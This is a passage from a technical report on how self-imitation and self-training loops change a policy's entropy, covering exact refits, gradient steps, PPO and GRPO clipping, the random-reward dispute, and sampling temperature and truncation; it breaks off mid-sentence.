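If a position has no effect on the score, its bits don't affect which strings survive, so the n survivors' bits at that position are n ordinary draws from the current probability. The position then follows the chain above and ends at all zeros or all ones by chance, which leaves no entropy there. A policy trained on actions selected by reward can drift in the same way between actions that earn equal reward.

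Giving every action a minimum probability above zero prevents any action from being lost permanently, because each can still reappear in later samples. For a policy, the designer could mix in a small share of uniformly random actions when generating data. This adds some entropy back in every round, but the data will occasionally include a bad action.

### One sample per state

The analysis so far assumes that the generator draws n actions in the same state. But a language model seldom receives the same long text twice, and a robot's camera practically never records the same image twice, so most states in the data have only one action.

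With n = 1, exact refit gives probability one to whichever action the generator drew in a state, so the entropy of that state drops to zero in one round. If many states have the probabilities from the toy example, 80% of them become always-left and 20% always-right. The overall frequency of left does not change, but the action now varies only between states and no longer within each state.

A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would behave like this. Neural networks, however, share parameters across states, so they pool samples from similar states. If a network treats 100 states as identical, one action from each is equivalent to 100 actions in a single state, and the expected loss is only about 0.005 nats.

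An intermediate rule is available for a softmax policy whose logits are linear in d parameters. If n is now the total number of samples and is much larger than d, an exact maximum-likelihood refit lowers the average entropy over the visited states by about d/(2n) nats. The argument has two steps:

1. At the maximum-likelihood fit of such a policy, its average NLL on the data equals its average entropy over the same states.
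2. Fitting d parameters to data that the model itself generated lowers the total NLL by about d/2 on average, a standard large-sample result.

The earlier formula (K − 1)/(2n) is the special case of a single state, where K probabilities that sum to one have K − 1 free parameters. The rule fails when there are far more parameters than samples, as there may be in a large network. Such a network could memorise every recorded action, or stay close to its old probabilities if training stops early, so the number of samples alone does not determine how much entropy it loses.

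Pooling slows drift but also makes states drift together. If 100 toy states drift separately until each is deterministic, about 80 end at left and 20 at right. If they share one probability, all 100 end at the same action, with an 80% chance of left and a 20% chance of right.

Gilestro found that small trained networks departed from exact refit in both directions. Recurrent and feedforward generators smoothed the data by giving some probability to items absent from their training samples. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, and items that had disappeared could return. An image autoencoder sharpened the data instead, favouring its most common outputs, and collapsed faster. Trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct modes to one within fifteen rounds.

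He reproduces both departures by adding one adjustment to exact refit, either a small rate of mutation towards a prior distribution or a temperature. A real network can therefore do better or worse than exact refit. His language-model experiments mostly concern merging models, so they do not establish which way a language model departs from exact refit when it retrains on its own text.

### Outside data

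Fresh data from a fixed outside source p* counteract drift because they keep reintroducing actions that the policy has lost. Suppose each refit uses n samples from the policy and m from p*. Let D and D* be the Gini–Simpson diversities of the policy and the source, respectively.

The diversity of the refitted policy is the chance that two random picks from the pool, with replacement, show different actions. There are (n + m)² ordered pairs of picks:

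- n(n − 1) pairs consist of two different self-generated samples, which differ with probability D.
- m(2n + m − 1) pairs consist of two different samples with at least one from outside. They differ with probability D*, once the policy's average equals p*.
- n + m pairs consist of the same sample twice and never differ.

Diversity stops changing, on average, when the old and new values are equal:

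D_eq = D* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

Gilestro gives this formula, and his simulations match it to within 0.5%. When m is much smaller than n, it reduces to about D* × 2m/(2m + 1). One outside sample per round then preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whatever the size of the self-generated batch. He concludes that the number of outside samples matters, not their share.

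That is true of the level at which diversity settles, but not of how fast it gets there. Each round, the gap between the policy's average probabilities and those of the source shrinks by a fraction n/(n + m) of its current size. With ten outside samples among two million, closing half the gap would take about 139,000 rounds. The share of outside samples therefore also matters for repairing a policy that has already sharpened.

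With a constant m, diversity always stays somewhat below that of the source. Let N_t be the number of samples in round t and α_t the share that comes from outside data. Zenil and colleagues show that the shortfall disappears if the shares sum to infinity over all rounds and the number of outside samples, N_t α_t, grows without limit. The share can still shrink to zero, as in their example, where α_t = 1/(t + 2) and N_t = (t + 2)². If the shares have a finite sum, some of the starting error remains permanently, unless one round uses only outside data.

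Preserving a particular rare action takes much more data than preserving overall diversity. An action with frequency p appears among m outside samples with probability about 1 − exp(−mp). Gilestro calculates that an action occurring once in 10,000 samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a round with 10,000 outside samples. Even if it appears, a single copy can be lost at the next refit.

The outside data also have to cover the right part of the problem. In a simulation with 1,000 items divided into ten topics, about half of one topic's rare items survived when all the real data went to that topic. When the same amount was spread over all ten topics, 7% did. By the same reasoning, human demonstrations protect a policy only in the states they cover and in states that the network treats as similar.

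### Accumulated data

The other remedy is to keep the earlier data and refit to everything collected so far. Suresh and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) in which combining synthetic data with the original data avoided collapse in several deep generative models. Gilestro notes that in this scheme the share of real data can fall to a tenth after ten rounds without causing collapse.

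Under exact refit, accumulation works even without outside data. In round j, the new batch makes up only 1/j of the pool, so it moves the fitted probability by 1/j as much as it would alone. This divides the variance of the movement by j², so the expected p(1 − p) is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nj²) instead of 1 − 1/n. The sum of 1/j² over all rounds is finite, so the total loss is limited.

The table compares the three schemes for the toy policy with ten self-generated samples per round. Each entry is the expected p(1 − p) as a percentage of its starting value. The outside source also goes left 80% of the time.

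| Round | New batch only | New batch plus one outside sample | All batches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 66% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 65% | 85% |
| Limit | 0% | 65% | 84% |

Accumulation preserves more spread than one outside sample does, but it does not correct errors. If the first batch contains six lefts, the next one comes from a policy that goes left 60% of the time. Later batches have less and less influence, so the policy settles near where the early batches put it. If the first batch consists of human data, the final policy is centred on that batch, including its sampling errors. Fresh outside data, by contrast, keep pulling the policy back towards the source.

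Old data also come from older policies, so if a reward or a verifier has since improved the policy, refitting to the whole archive undoes part of the improvement. Keeping a store of fixed size and discarding its oldest batches limits this problem but only slows drift. Under exact refitting, the policy can no longer produce an action once the last recorded copy of it has left the store.

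## Gradient steps on the policy's own samples

Training programs rarely fit each batch to convergence. They usually take one or a few small steps and move on, so the learner stops well short of the recorded frequencies. To first order, one such step leaves entropy unchanged on average. Over a long run, entropy depends on smaller second-order effects, on how often the program reuses a batch, and on details of the loss that break this neutrality. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

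### One sampled action

Suppose the policy samples action k, and the program takes a gradient step of size α on −log p_k, where p_i = π(i|s). If the logits are free parameters, the step raises the logit of k by α(1 − p_k) and lowers every other logit z_i by αp_i.

The derivation for slightly cold sampling gave the derivative of entropy with respect to each logit. Since the mean of log p is −H, that derivative is −p_i(H + log p_i). Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it as −S_i, where

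S_i = p_i(H + log p_i)

Multiplying each logit's movement by its derivative and adding up gives the first-order change in entropy:

ΔH = −α(S_k − Σ_i p_i S_i) = −α(S_k − E[S])

Sampling an action therefore lowers entropy if its S is above the policy's average and raises entropy if its S is below. For the toy policy, which goes left with probability 0.8, S is 0.222 for left and −0.222 for right, with an average of 0.133. Sampling left changes entropy by −0.089α, and sampling right changes it by +0.355α. The policy samples left four times as often as right, so the two effects cancel on average.

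They cancel for any policy, because the average of S_k over actions drawn from p is E[S] by definition. Wang and colleagues state this as a corollary and check it on a training batch of a language model, where the mean of S_k − E[S] was about a thousandth of the mean of S_k. They extend it to samples from an older policy if the loss weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which plain imitation does not do.

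They also tested whether S predicts the direction of entropy change in a real network, where all tokens share parameters. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they kept only some of the token updates from correct answers. Entropy fell when they kept the updates for tokens with positive S and rose when they kept those for tokens with negative S.

### The second-order term

With two actions, the policy is easiest to follow through its log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of left. A recorded left raises z by 2α(1 − p), and a recorded right lowers it by 2αp. The change in z has mean zero but mean square 4α²p(1 − p).

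Entropy has the derivatives dH/dz = −zp(1 − p) and d²H/dz² = p(1 − p)(z(2p − 1) − 1). Multiplying half the second derivative by the mean square gives

E[ΔH] ≈ 2α²(p(1 − p))²(z(2p − 1) − 1)

This is negative when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82 and positive outside that range, so a fairly undecided policy loses entropy on average and a confident one gains some. The effect is tiny for small steps. At α = 0.1, the toy policy loses less than 0.0001 nats per step. Averaging the loss over n actions divides the effect by n.

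Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find the same two thresholds, 0.176 and 0.824, for training with random rewards. Their update rule divides each step by the probability of the sampled action, so their formula lacks the factor (p(1 − p))². They also estimated the sign of the entropy change for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 questions. On 358 of the questions, the model was confident enough for the formula to predict rising entropy.

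### Why long runs stay near determinism

Although confident policies gain entropy on average, a long run does not hover around 82%. The policy reaches the nearly deterministic region by chance and then stays there for a very long time, because its steps shrink as it becomes more certain. At p = 0.999, the mean square change in the log-odds per step is 160 times smaller than at p = 0.8, so the policy needs about 160 times as many steps to move the same distance in log-odds.

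A policy that starts with equal probability on two actions, trained with α = 0.1 and one sample per step, takes on average about 600 steps to put 90% probability on one of them, 6,000 to reach 99% and 55,000 to reach 99.9%. As the run gets longer, the fraction of steps at which the policy is nearly deterministic approaches one.

A finite step in the logits never permanently eliminates an action, as exact refit can. Gradient steps also keep the average log-odds constant, rather than the average probability, which gives the initially rarer action a better chance of becoming dominant. About 35% of toy runs first reach 99% certainty on right, compared with about 20% under exact refit.

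The time this drift takes grows with 1/α², so at α = 0.01 the policy needs about 600,000 steps to become 99% certain. If a model sharpens within a few hundred updates, sampling noise in single small steps probably isn't the cause, unless shared parameters make the effective step in the logits much larger.

### Repeated passes over one batch

The zero average depends on the samples being independent of the current learner, given its probabilities. This is true on the first pass, but by the second the learner has already moved towards these particular samples, and it moves further in the same direction.

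If a share p̂ of the actions in the batch are left, each full pass moves the log-odds of left by 2α(p̂ − p). Suppose nine of ten recorded actions are left and α = 0.5. The toy policy's probability of left rises from 0.8 to 0.815 after one pass and 0.875 after ten, and approaches 0.9. If all ten actions are left, the probability keeps rising towards 1 with every further pass.

The first gradient step barely changes expected entropy. With more passes over the same batch, the policy approaches an exact fit to the batch frequencies, and an exact fit always lowers expected entropy. Expected entropy can rise before it falls. If a policy goes left 90% of the time, for example, a few passes over a large batch raise its expected entropy slightly. Expected entropy drops below its starting value once the policy has moved about three quarters of the way to the batch frequencies.

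Fresh samples from a fixed generator instead pull the learner back towards the generator on average. If the generator goes left with probability 0.8 and the learner has moved to 0.85, a new sample changes the learner's log-odds by −0.1α on average. Li and colleagues prove the general result. For small differences, the expected update points in the direction of the vector from the learner's parameters to the generator's, multiplied by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. Their recipe takes two steps per batch, each on a different half of the answers, so the second step does not repeat the noise of the first and tends to undo part of it.

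### Constant rewards and baselines

Plain self-imitation is a policy-gradient update in which every action gets a reward of 1. Any other positive constant only rescales the step, so REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, is self-imitation when the reward is a positive constant and there is no baseline.

A baseline is a number that the program subtracts from every reward, usually the average reward. The difference is the advantage. By the score identity, a constant baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not the expected gradient. If the reward is constant, subtracting the average reward makes every advantage zero and the policy does not move, so this baseline would remove all the drift in plain self-imitation.

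The same noise is present when rewards differ slightly. If left earns 1 and right earns 0.9, the toy policy's log-odds move by 0.032α on average, with or without a baseline. The standard deviation for one sample is 0.736α without a baseline and 0.048α with the average reward of 0.98 subtracted. Without the baseline, most of each step is self-imitation unrelated to which action is better.

Random rewards leave the noise in place even with a baseline. If a coin flip sets the advantage to +1 or −1, the log-odds still don't move on average, and their mean square movement is the same as under a constant reward of 1, so the expected entropy change is also the same up to second order. Experiments with random rewards therefore show whether a training program is neutral when it receives no information about quality.

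### Averaging over tokens

Dividing the loss by the number of tokens favours short answers, and this bias compounds over repeated rounds. In the earlier example with a one-token and a two-token answer, the odds of the short answer double every round if the learner fits the length-weighted loss exactly on unlimited data. If the short answer's probability starts at 80%, it rises to 89% and then 94%. If it starts at 20%, it reaches 50% after two rounds and keeps rising. Entropy rises at first in the second case, but both policies end up almost always giving the short answer.

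The strength of the bias depends on how the program normalises the loss. Some programs divide each answer's loss by that answer's length, in which case a larger batch does not weaken the bias. Others, including that of Li and colleagues, divide the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch. This total varies relatively little in a large batch, so the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. When the short answer has a probability of 0.8, the expected push on its logit is 0.08 with one answer in the batch and about 0.0017 with 64.

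### Clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement learning methods that can take several steps on each batch. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Both methods replace log π with the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. On the first step, the gradient is the same as with log π. On later steps, clipping limits how far the ratio can move.

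When an action has a positive advantage, the program stops making it more likely once the ratio passes the upper limit, often 1.2. In the toy policy, right reaches this limit at a probability of 0.24 and left at 0.96. An action that starts above 0.83 can never reach it, since its probability cannot exceed 1. When an action has a negative advantage, the program stops making it less likely once the ratio falls below the lower limit, often 0.8.

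By the one-step formula, reinforcing a rare action raises entropy and discouraging one lowers it, so the limit that stops the first kind of update lowers entropy and the limit that stops the second raises it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both effects for simplified updates in states where one action dominates. Language models meet this condition in most positions. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of positions. In a model with random initial weights, which spreads probability almost evenly, clipping had no clear effect on entropy.

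Park and colleagues also tested the upper and lower clipping limits separately in a real network. They copied a 3-billion-parameter model after its first update on a batch and changed only the clipping rule for the second update. The upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005 nats. When they applied both limits and used random rewards, entropy fell over a whole training run.

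A constant positive reward without a baseline gives every action a positive advantage, so only PPO's upper clipping limit on the probability ratio applies. Self-imitation with a PPO-type loss should therefore lose entropy when training takes several gradient steps per batch. This argument doesn't cover the ordinary log-likelihood loss, which has no probability ratio to clip.

Many training programs also shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a set maximum, which can have a similar effect. In the toy policy, a recorded right produces a gradient of length 1.13 and a recorded left produces one of length 0.28. A maximum of 1 shrinks only the gradient from a recorded right, which leaves an average push of 0.037α towards left. The effect should be much weaker in a large batch, where the maximum applies to the combined gradient.

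### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained with correct rewards. They attributed the gain to clipping, which they argue amplifies behaviour the model already favoured after pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

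Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO raised or lowered it considerably. In a simple choice among fixed options, with no language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were initially more likely. Plain REINFORCE did not drift, which is what the score identity predicts.

Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping caused the accuracy gains. They repeated the experiment with a different prompt and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

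That ratio does not rule out the original explanation, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. After about 300 updates, the total effect of a small consistent bias can exceed that of random steps 17 times its size. The runs without clipping are better evidence against the original explanation.

Their explanation is that stronger models suffer less damage from random rewards, where damage means the learning signal that correct answers lose when random rewards replace true ones. But by their formula, the expected damage equals the entire signal that true rewards would have given. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no net reinforcement on average, however strong the model is. This explanation may account for why stronger models train more steadily, but not for why random rewards would improve them.

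Another possibility is contamination, where the pretraining data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on ten-step calculations. Its explanation combines clipping and contamination, in that clipping favours likely tokens, and in Qwen those tokens retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and identifies network layers involved in retrieving them.

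Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also improved a distilled Llama model, which was trained on a stronger model's answers. However, they describe its base and teacher models as contaminated on MATH-500 too, which weakens the comparison.

The evidence is more consistent on entropy than on accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell with clipping and rose without it. Park and colleagues found that random rewards with clipping lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Since large accuracy gains appeared mainly in Qwen, lower entropy cannot be enough to produce them. On harder training problems, Chen and colleagues saw Qwen's entropy fall while its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

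### Removing the tokens that change entropy most

Wang and colleagues use the one-step formula to slow the loss of entropy during training with correct-answer rewards. Their two methods keep the ratio limits unchanged and discard the gradients of tokens with extreme values of S. Clip_B discards a token's gradient if the token's S is too many standard deviations from the batch average. Clip_V first subtracts E[S] at the token's position from S, which follows the formula more closely but takes slightly more computation. Wang and colleagues apply both methods only to tokens in incorrect answers.

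Clip_B and Clip_V both kept entropy well above its level under ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 53.0% accuracy on 500 held-out problems under GRPO, 60.4% with Clip_B and 61.9% with Clip_V. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 48.0% under GRPO and about 49.7% with either method.

On AIME 2024, the smaller model's pass@32 rose from 50.0% to 56.7% with Clip_B and to 53.3% with Clip_V. The set has only 30 problems, so the model solved two more problems with Clip_B and one more with Clip_V. On three other models, average accuracy improved in 15 of 18 comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points.

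## Sampling temperature and truncation

Self-imitation is neutral on average only if the generator samples from the same distribution that the learner fits. This fails if the program generates data at a different temperature, or discards unlikely tokens before sampling. The data distribution then differs from the policy, and training pushes the policy in a consistent direction even with unlimited data. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

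### The temperature-ratio target

Let z be the generator's logits in some state, τ_s the sampling temperature, and τ_t the training temperature, by which the loss divides the learner's logits. The actions in the data have the distribution softmax(z/τ_s). By the cross-entropy identity, the loss is lowest when the learner's distribution softmax(z′/τ_t) is the same. Two softmax distributions are equal exactly when their inputs differ by a constant, so

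z′ = (τ_t/τ_s) z + c

Li and colleagues derive the target logits for their self-training loop, which are the original logits multiplied by the ratio of the training temperature to the sampling temperature, plus a constant c. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A program that samples and fits at 0.5 therefore leaves the logits unchanged, apart from c. With a training temperature of 1, sampling at 0.5 doubles the logits, which squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

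If three actions have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives the target (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. Before the first update, the expected push on the three logits is (+0.18, −0.10, −0.08), whereas in the neutral case all three values are zero.

Drawing more samples does not reduce the entropy lost to cooling. When the toy policy with 80% lefts samples at a temperature of 0.91, it loses 0.031 nats after an exact refit, even with unlimited data. At temperature 1, an exact refit to 1,000 samples lowers its entropy by about 0.0005 nats on average. At that batch size, mild cooling therefore removes about 60 times as much entropy as drift does.

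Slight cooling makes an action more likely only if its NLL is below the policy's entropy. In the three-action example, the first action has an NLL of 0.51 nats and becomes more likely, while the second has an NLL of 1.20 nats and becomes less likely. If the policy has a long tail of unlikely actions, the second-ranked action can gain probability at first, then lose it once the tail has gone and the entropy has fallen below that action's NLL.

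The target assumes that the learner can fit each state separately and that the loss sums over tokens. Averaging over tokens adds the length bias described earlier. The formula also applies only to states the generator visits.

### Compounding over rounds

If the refitted policy generates the next batch at a temperature of 0.5, the next refit doubles the logits again, to four times their original size. The probabilities become (0.94, 0.06, 0.00) and entropy falls to 0.23 nats. Each exact refit divides the logits by the sampling temperature, so ten refits at 0.9 multiply them by 2.87. The resulting policy is the same as the original policy sampled at a temperature of 0.35.

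With unlimited data, the loop always ends at the action that started out most likely, whereas drift can end at a different one. Drift can also break an exact tie between two actions, which temperature alone cannot do. Once a finite batch has moved an even choice to 60–40, the next round at temperature 0.5 moves it to 69–31 on average.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes similar compounding in a related loop, where the teacher is the student with extra feedback on the task. It reports that any entropy the student loses is also missing from the next teacher. Entropy collapsed when the student minimised the reverse KL divergence, and a slowly changing teacher counteracted the loss.

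Lowering the temperature for each token is also different from lowering it for whole answers, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose the first token of an answer is "left" with probability 0.6 or "right" with probability 0.4. "Right" ends the answer, while "left" is followed by one of three equally likely final tokens. "Right" is then the most likely complete answer, because the other three each have probability 0.2. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 raises the probability of "left" to 0.69, but applying the same temperature to complete answers, which means squaring their probabilities and renormalising, would lower it to 0.43.

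In this example, the entropy of the complete answer rises from 1.33 to 1.38 nats in the first cold round, because the policy reaches the three-way choice more often. Later rounds lower it towards 1.10 nats, the entropy of the three-way choice itself. Cooling cannot reduce that entropy because the three tokens are equally likely.

### Sampling above temperature one

A sampling temperature above the training temperature shrinks the logits and raises entropy. At a sampling temperature of 2, a model with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gets a training target of (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), which has an entropy of 1.04 nats. Repeated rounds move the model toward equal probabilities for all three options, where the entropy is 1.10 nats.

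*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that raising the temperature adds entropy while changing the policy as little as possible. Among all distributions with at least a given amount more entropy than the policy, the one with the smallest KL divergence from it is the policy itself at some temperature above 1.

*Internalize the Temperature* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) used this effect to restore entropy to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning had reduced their mean entropy to below 0.08 nats per token. At each step, the model generated answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards its own probabilities at temperature 1.2. Entropy recovered to above 0.12 nats within 6 steps for the smaller model and 15 for the larger.

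Their loss compares whole next-token distributions instead of scoring sampled tokens. In any given state, its main version has the same expected gradient as maximum likelihood on tokens sampled at temperature 1.2, but without the sampling noise. However, the texts were generated without the raised temperature, so the experiment does not exactly reproduce training on text sampled at 1.2.

Entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped. Yang and colleagues suggest that some unlikely openings had become common enough to appear in the generated answers, and that these led the model to generate text it had not produced before. When they started from models that still had high entropy, entropy grew out of control within a few steps. This is the same compounding as in the previous section but in the opposite direction, because each step takes its target from a model that is already flatter.

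### Top-k and top-p truncation

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the generator samples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tune language models on their own unchecked programs, usually with both common forms of truncation. Their software chooses each token as follows:

1. It divides the logits by the sampling temperature.
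2. Top-k filtering keeps the k tokens with the largest logits.
3. The software rescales the survivors' probabilities to sum to one. Top-p filtering then keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches p.
4. It rescales again and samples one of the remaining tokens.

With a temperature of 2, k = 2 and p = 0.8, step 1 turns the three-action policy into (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). Top-k removes the third action, and rescaling leaves 0.59 and 0.41. Top-p keeps both remaining actions because the first action's probability is below 0.8. The learner therefore fits (0.59, 0.41, 0).

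Temperature does not change the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at any temperature. Temperature then affects only the relative probabilities of the kept tokens, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) notes for distillation with a fixed top-k. Top-p can keep different tokens at different temperatures. With p = 0.85 and no top-k, it keeps two of the three-action policy's actions at temperature 1 and all three at temperature 2.

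Top-k and top-p both change the policy even at temperature 1. If each refit is exact, top-k with a fixed k has its full effect in the first round, because later rounds keep the same k actions. Top-p can remove more actions in later rounds. For example, with p = 0.65, the first round removes the third action and leaves (0.67, 0.33). The first action's probability now exceeds 0.65, so the second round removes the other action and the policy becomes deterministic.

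Repeated top-p filtering at temperature 1 stops removing actions only when every remaining action has a probability above 1 − p. At p = 0.95, each must have a probability above 5%, so a state can keep at most 19 actions. The filter can therefore remove most of a loop's rare actions, even though sampling at temperature 1 seems neutral.

Ordinary generation settings can combine a temperature below 1 with truncation. Zhang and colleagues list the recommended settings for Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. A self-imitation loop that generated data with these settings and fitted at temperature 1 would sharpen and truncate the policy in every round.

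### Support compression and within-support reshaping

Zhang and colleagues split the loss on such data into separate effects of truncation and temperature. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation in some state, K the total probability that the learner gives to S, and T the sampling temperature. The training temperature is 1. Let q be the data distribution, π_S the learner's distribution restricted to S and rescaled, and π_{S,T} the same distribution at temperature T. Then

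loss = −log K + (1 − T) H_{1/T}(π_S) + T KL(q‖π_{S,T}) + constant

H_{1/T} is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T. It belongs to a family of measures of spread,

H_α(π) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ_a π(a)^α

which approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1.

The first term produces support compression, which moves probability from discarded tokens to kept ones. The second produces within-support reshaping. Its coefficient is negative when T is above 1, so the loss falls as probability spreads more evenly among the kept tokens, and when T is below 1 the loss falls as probability becomes more concentrated. The KL term is zero before the first update and limits how far the learner can move from the generator's relative probabilities.

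In the example with T = 2 and k = 2, the loss falls from 0.798 to 0.678 nats as the learner fits the data. Support compression accounts for 0.105 nats of this fall, and the other two terms together account for 0.014. The first expected push on the logits is (−0.01, +0.11, −0.10), so training slightly lowers the top action's logit, raises the second's, and suppresses the third's.

Zhang and colleagues also divide entropy into three parts:

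H(π) = h(K) + K H(π_S) + (1 − K) H(π_rest)

Here h(K) is the entropy of the two-way choice between kept and discarded tokens, and π_rest is the learner's distribution over the discarded ones. In the example, h(K) falls from 0.325 nats to zero, while the contribution from the kept actions rises from 0.573 to 0.678. The discarded contribution is zero throughout because only one action is discarded. Total entropy therefore falls by 0.220 nats, even though the choice between the two kept actions has become more even.

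The table compares four ways of generating data from the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which has an entropy of 0.898 nats. It assumes unlimited data and an exact refit at temperature 1 in each round.

| Sampling | Policy after one round | Entropy after one round | After two | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.594 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.038 | 1.082 | 1.099 |
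| Temperature 1, top-k = 2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Temperature 2, top-k = 2 | 0.59, 0.41, 0 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.693 |

Under gradient training, a discarded token's probability approaches zero but never reaches it, because the gradient on the token's logit shrinks in proportion to that probability.

### Different effects in different states

The same sampling settings can sharpen the token distribution at one position and leave several options open at another. Zhang and colleagues call a position a lock if only one or very few tokens fit, as in the middle of a line of code, and a fork if several continuations are reasonable.

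Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.9 to one token at a lock, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens at a fork. In both states, the remaining 0.1 is spread almost evenly over 1,000 other tokens. Zhang and colleagues generated data for two of their Qwen models at a temperature of 1.6, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. Under those settings, only the top token remains at the lock, so its target probability is 1. All three main tokens remain at the fork, with target probabilities of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. Before training, their shares of their combined probability were 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22.

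Without truncation, the same temperature would have been harmful at the lock, lowering the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.23. This is because raising the temperature multiplies the tail's small probabilities by much more than it changes the large one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a constructed 16-token problem where each successful path has one fork and three locks. The original policy succeeded 8.3% of the time at its best decoding temperature, 0.64. After training on truncated samples, it succeeded 13.8% of the time at its best temperature, 2.09. Training had made the locks reliable enough to decode at a higher temperature, which helped at the fork.

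The gain in this problem came from truncation rather than a high sampling temperature. The training data was sampled at a temperature of 0.9, and an exact fit to untruncated samples would only have changed which decoding temperature was best. The problem was built around the conflict between locks and forks, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it matters in real code. Measurements of Qwen3-30B-Instruct are consistent with this mechanism. After training, the top-ranked tokens held more of the probability, and raising the temperature left more tokens available after truncation.

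### Why shared weights learn more than a temperature

If every state had its own logits, self-imitation on untruncated samples would only change the policy's temperature, which a user could do at decoding time instead. With shared weights, an update that fits the target in one state also changes the policy in other states.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has two actions and two parameters, a and b. In a state given by a number x, the policy chooses action 1 with probability σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The parameters start at a = 1 and b = 0. The only training state is x = 1, where the initial policy chooses action 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The generator samples from this initial policy at temperature 0.5, so the target probability is σ(1/0.5) = σ(2) = 0.881.

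Any parameters with a + b = 2 fit that target exactly. Pure temperature scaling would give a = 2 and b = 0. But at x = 1, a and b have identical gradients, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and ends at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

The difference appears in states outside the training data. At x = −0.1, the initial policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.475, and no decoding temperature can raise this above 0.5. Pure scaling would lower it to 0.450. The trained policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.587, so training has changed the preferred action. The training data contain no information about which action is correct in that state. If it is action 1, success rises from 0.475 to 0.587, and if it is action 0, success falls from 0.525 to 0.413.

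Cold sampling can raise entropy at other values of x. At x = −0.5, the same training moves the probability of action 1 from 0.378 to 0.438, closer to 0.5, so entropy rises from 0.663 to 0.685 nats. Entropy rises for every x between −1 and −0.2.

Li and colleagues looked for similar changes in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 rounds of self-training. They gave the original and self-trained versions the same 240 partial answers and compared their next-token predictions. The most likely token changed clearly in seven cases, and no temperature adjustment could have caused that. Li and colleagues do not claim that these seven changes explain the model's gain in accuracy.

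The single multiplier of the original logits that best reproduced the trained model's predictions was 1.10. Even with this multiplier, the two sets of predictions differed by an average KL divergence of 0.046 nats. Exact refits at a sampling temperature of 0.9 would have multiplied the logits by about 5 × 10¹³ in 300 rounds. The trained model took only two small steps per round and changed by a tiny fraction of that amount, so the temperature-ratio target predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

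## Selecting or weighting samples by reward

Temperature and truncation change a policy without any information about which actions are good. A reward supplies that information, and the simplest way to use it is to imitate only the samples that succeed. This is still maximum likelihood on self-generated data, but the selected data are better than the policy that produced them. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

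### The filtered target

Let r(a) be the probability that action a succeeds in state s. If a program keeps only the successes, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of actions in the remaining data:

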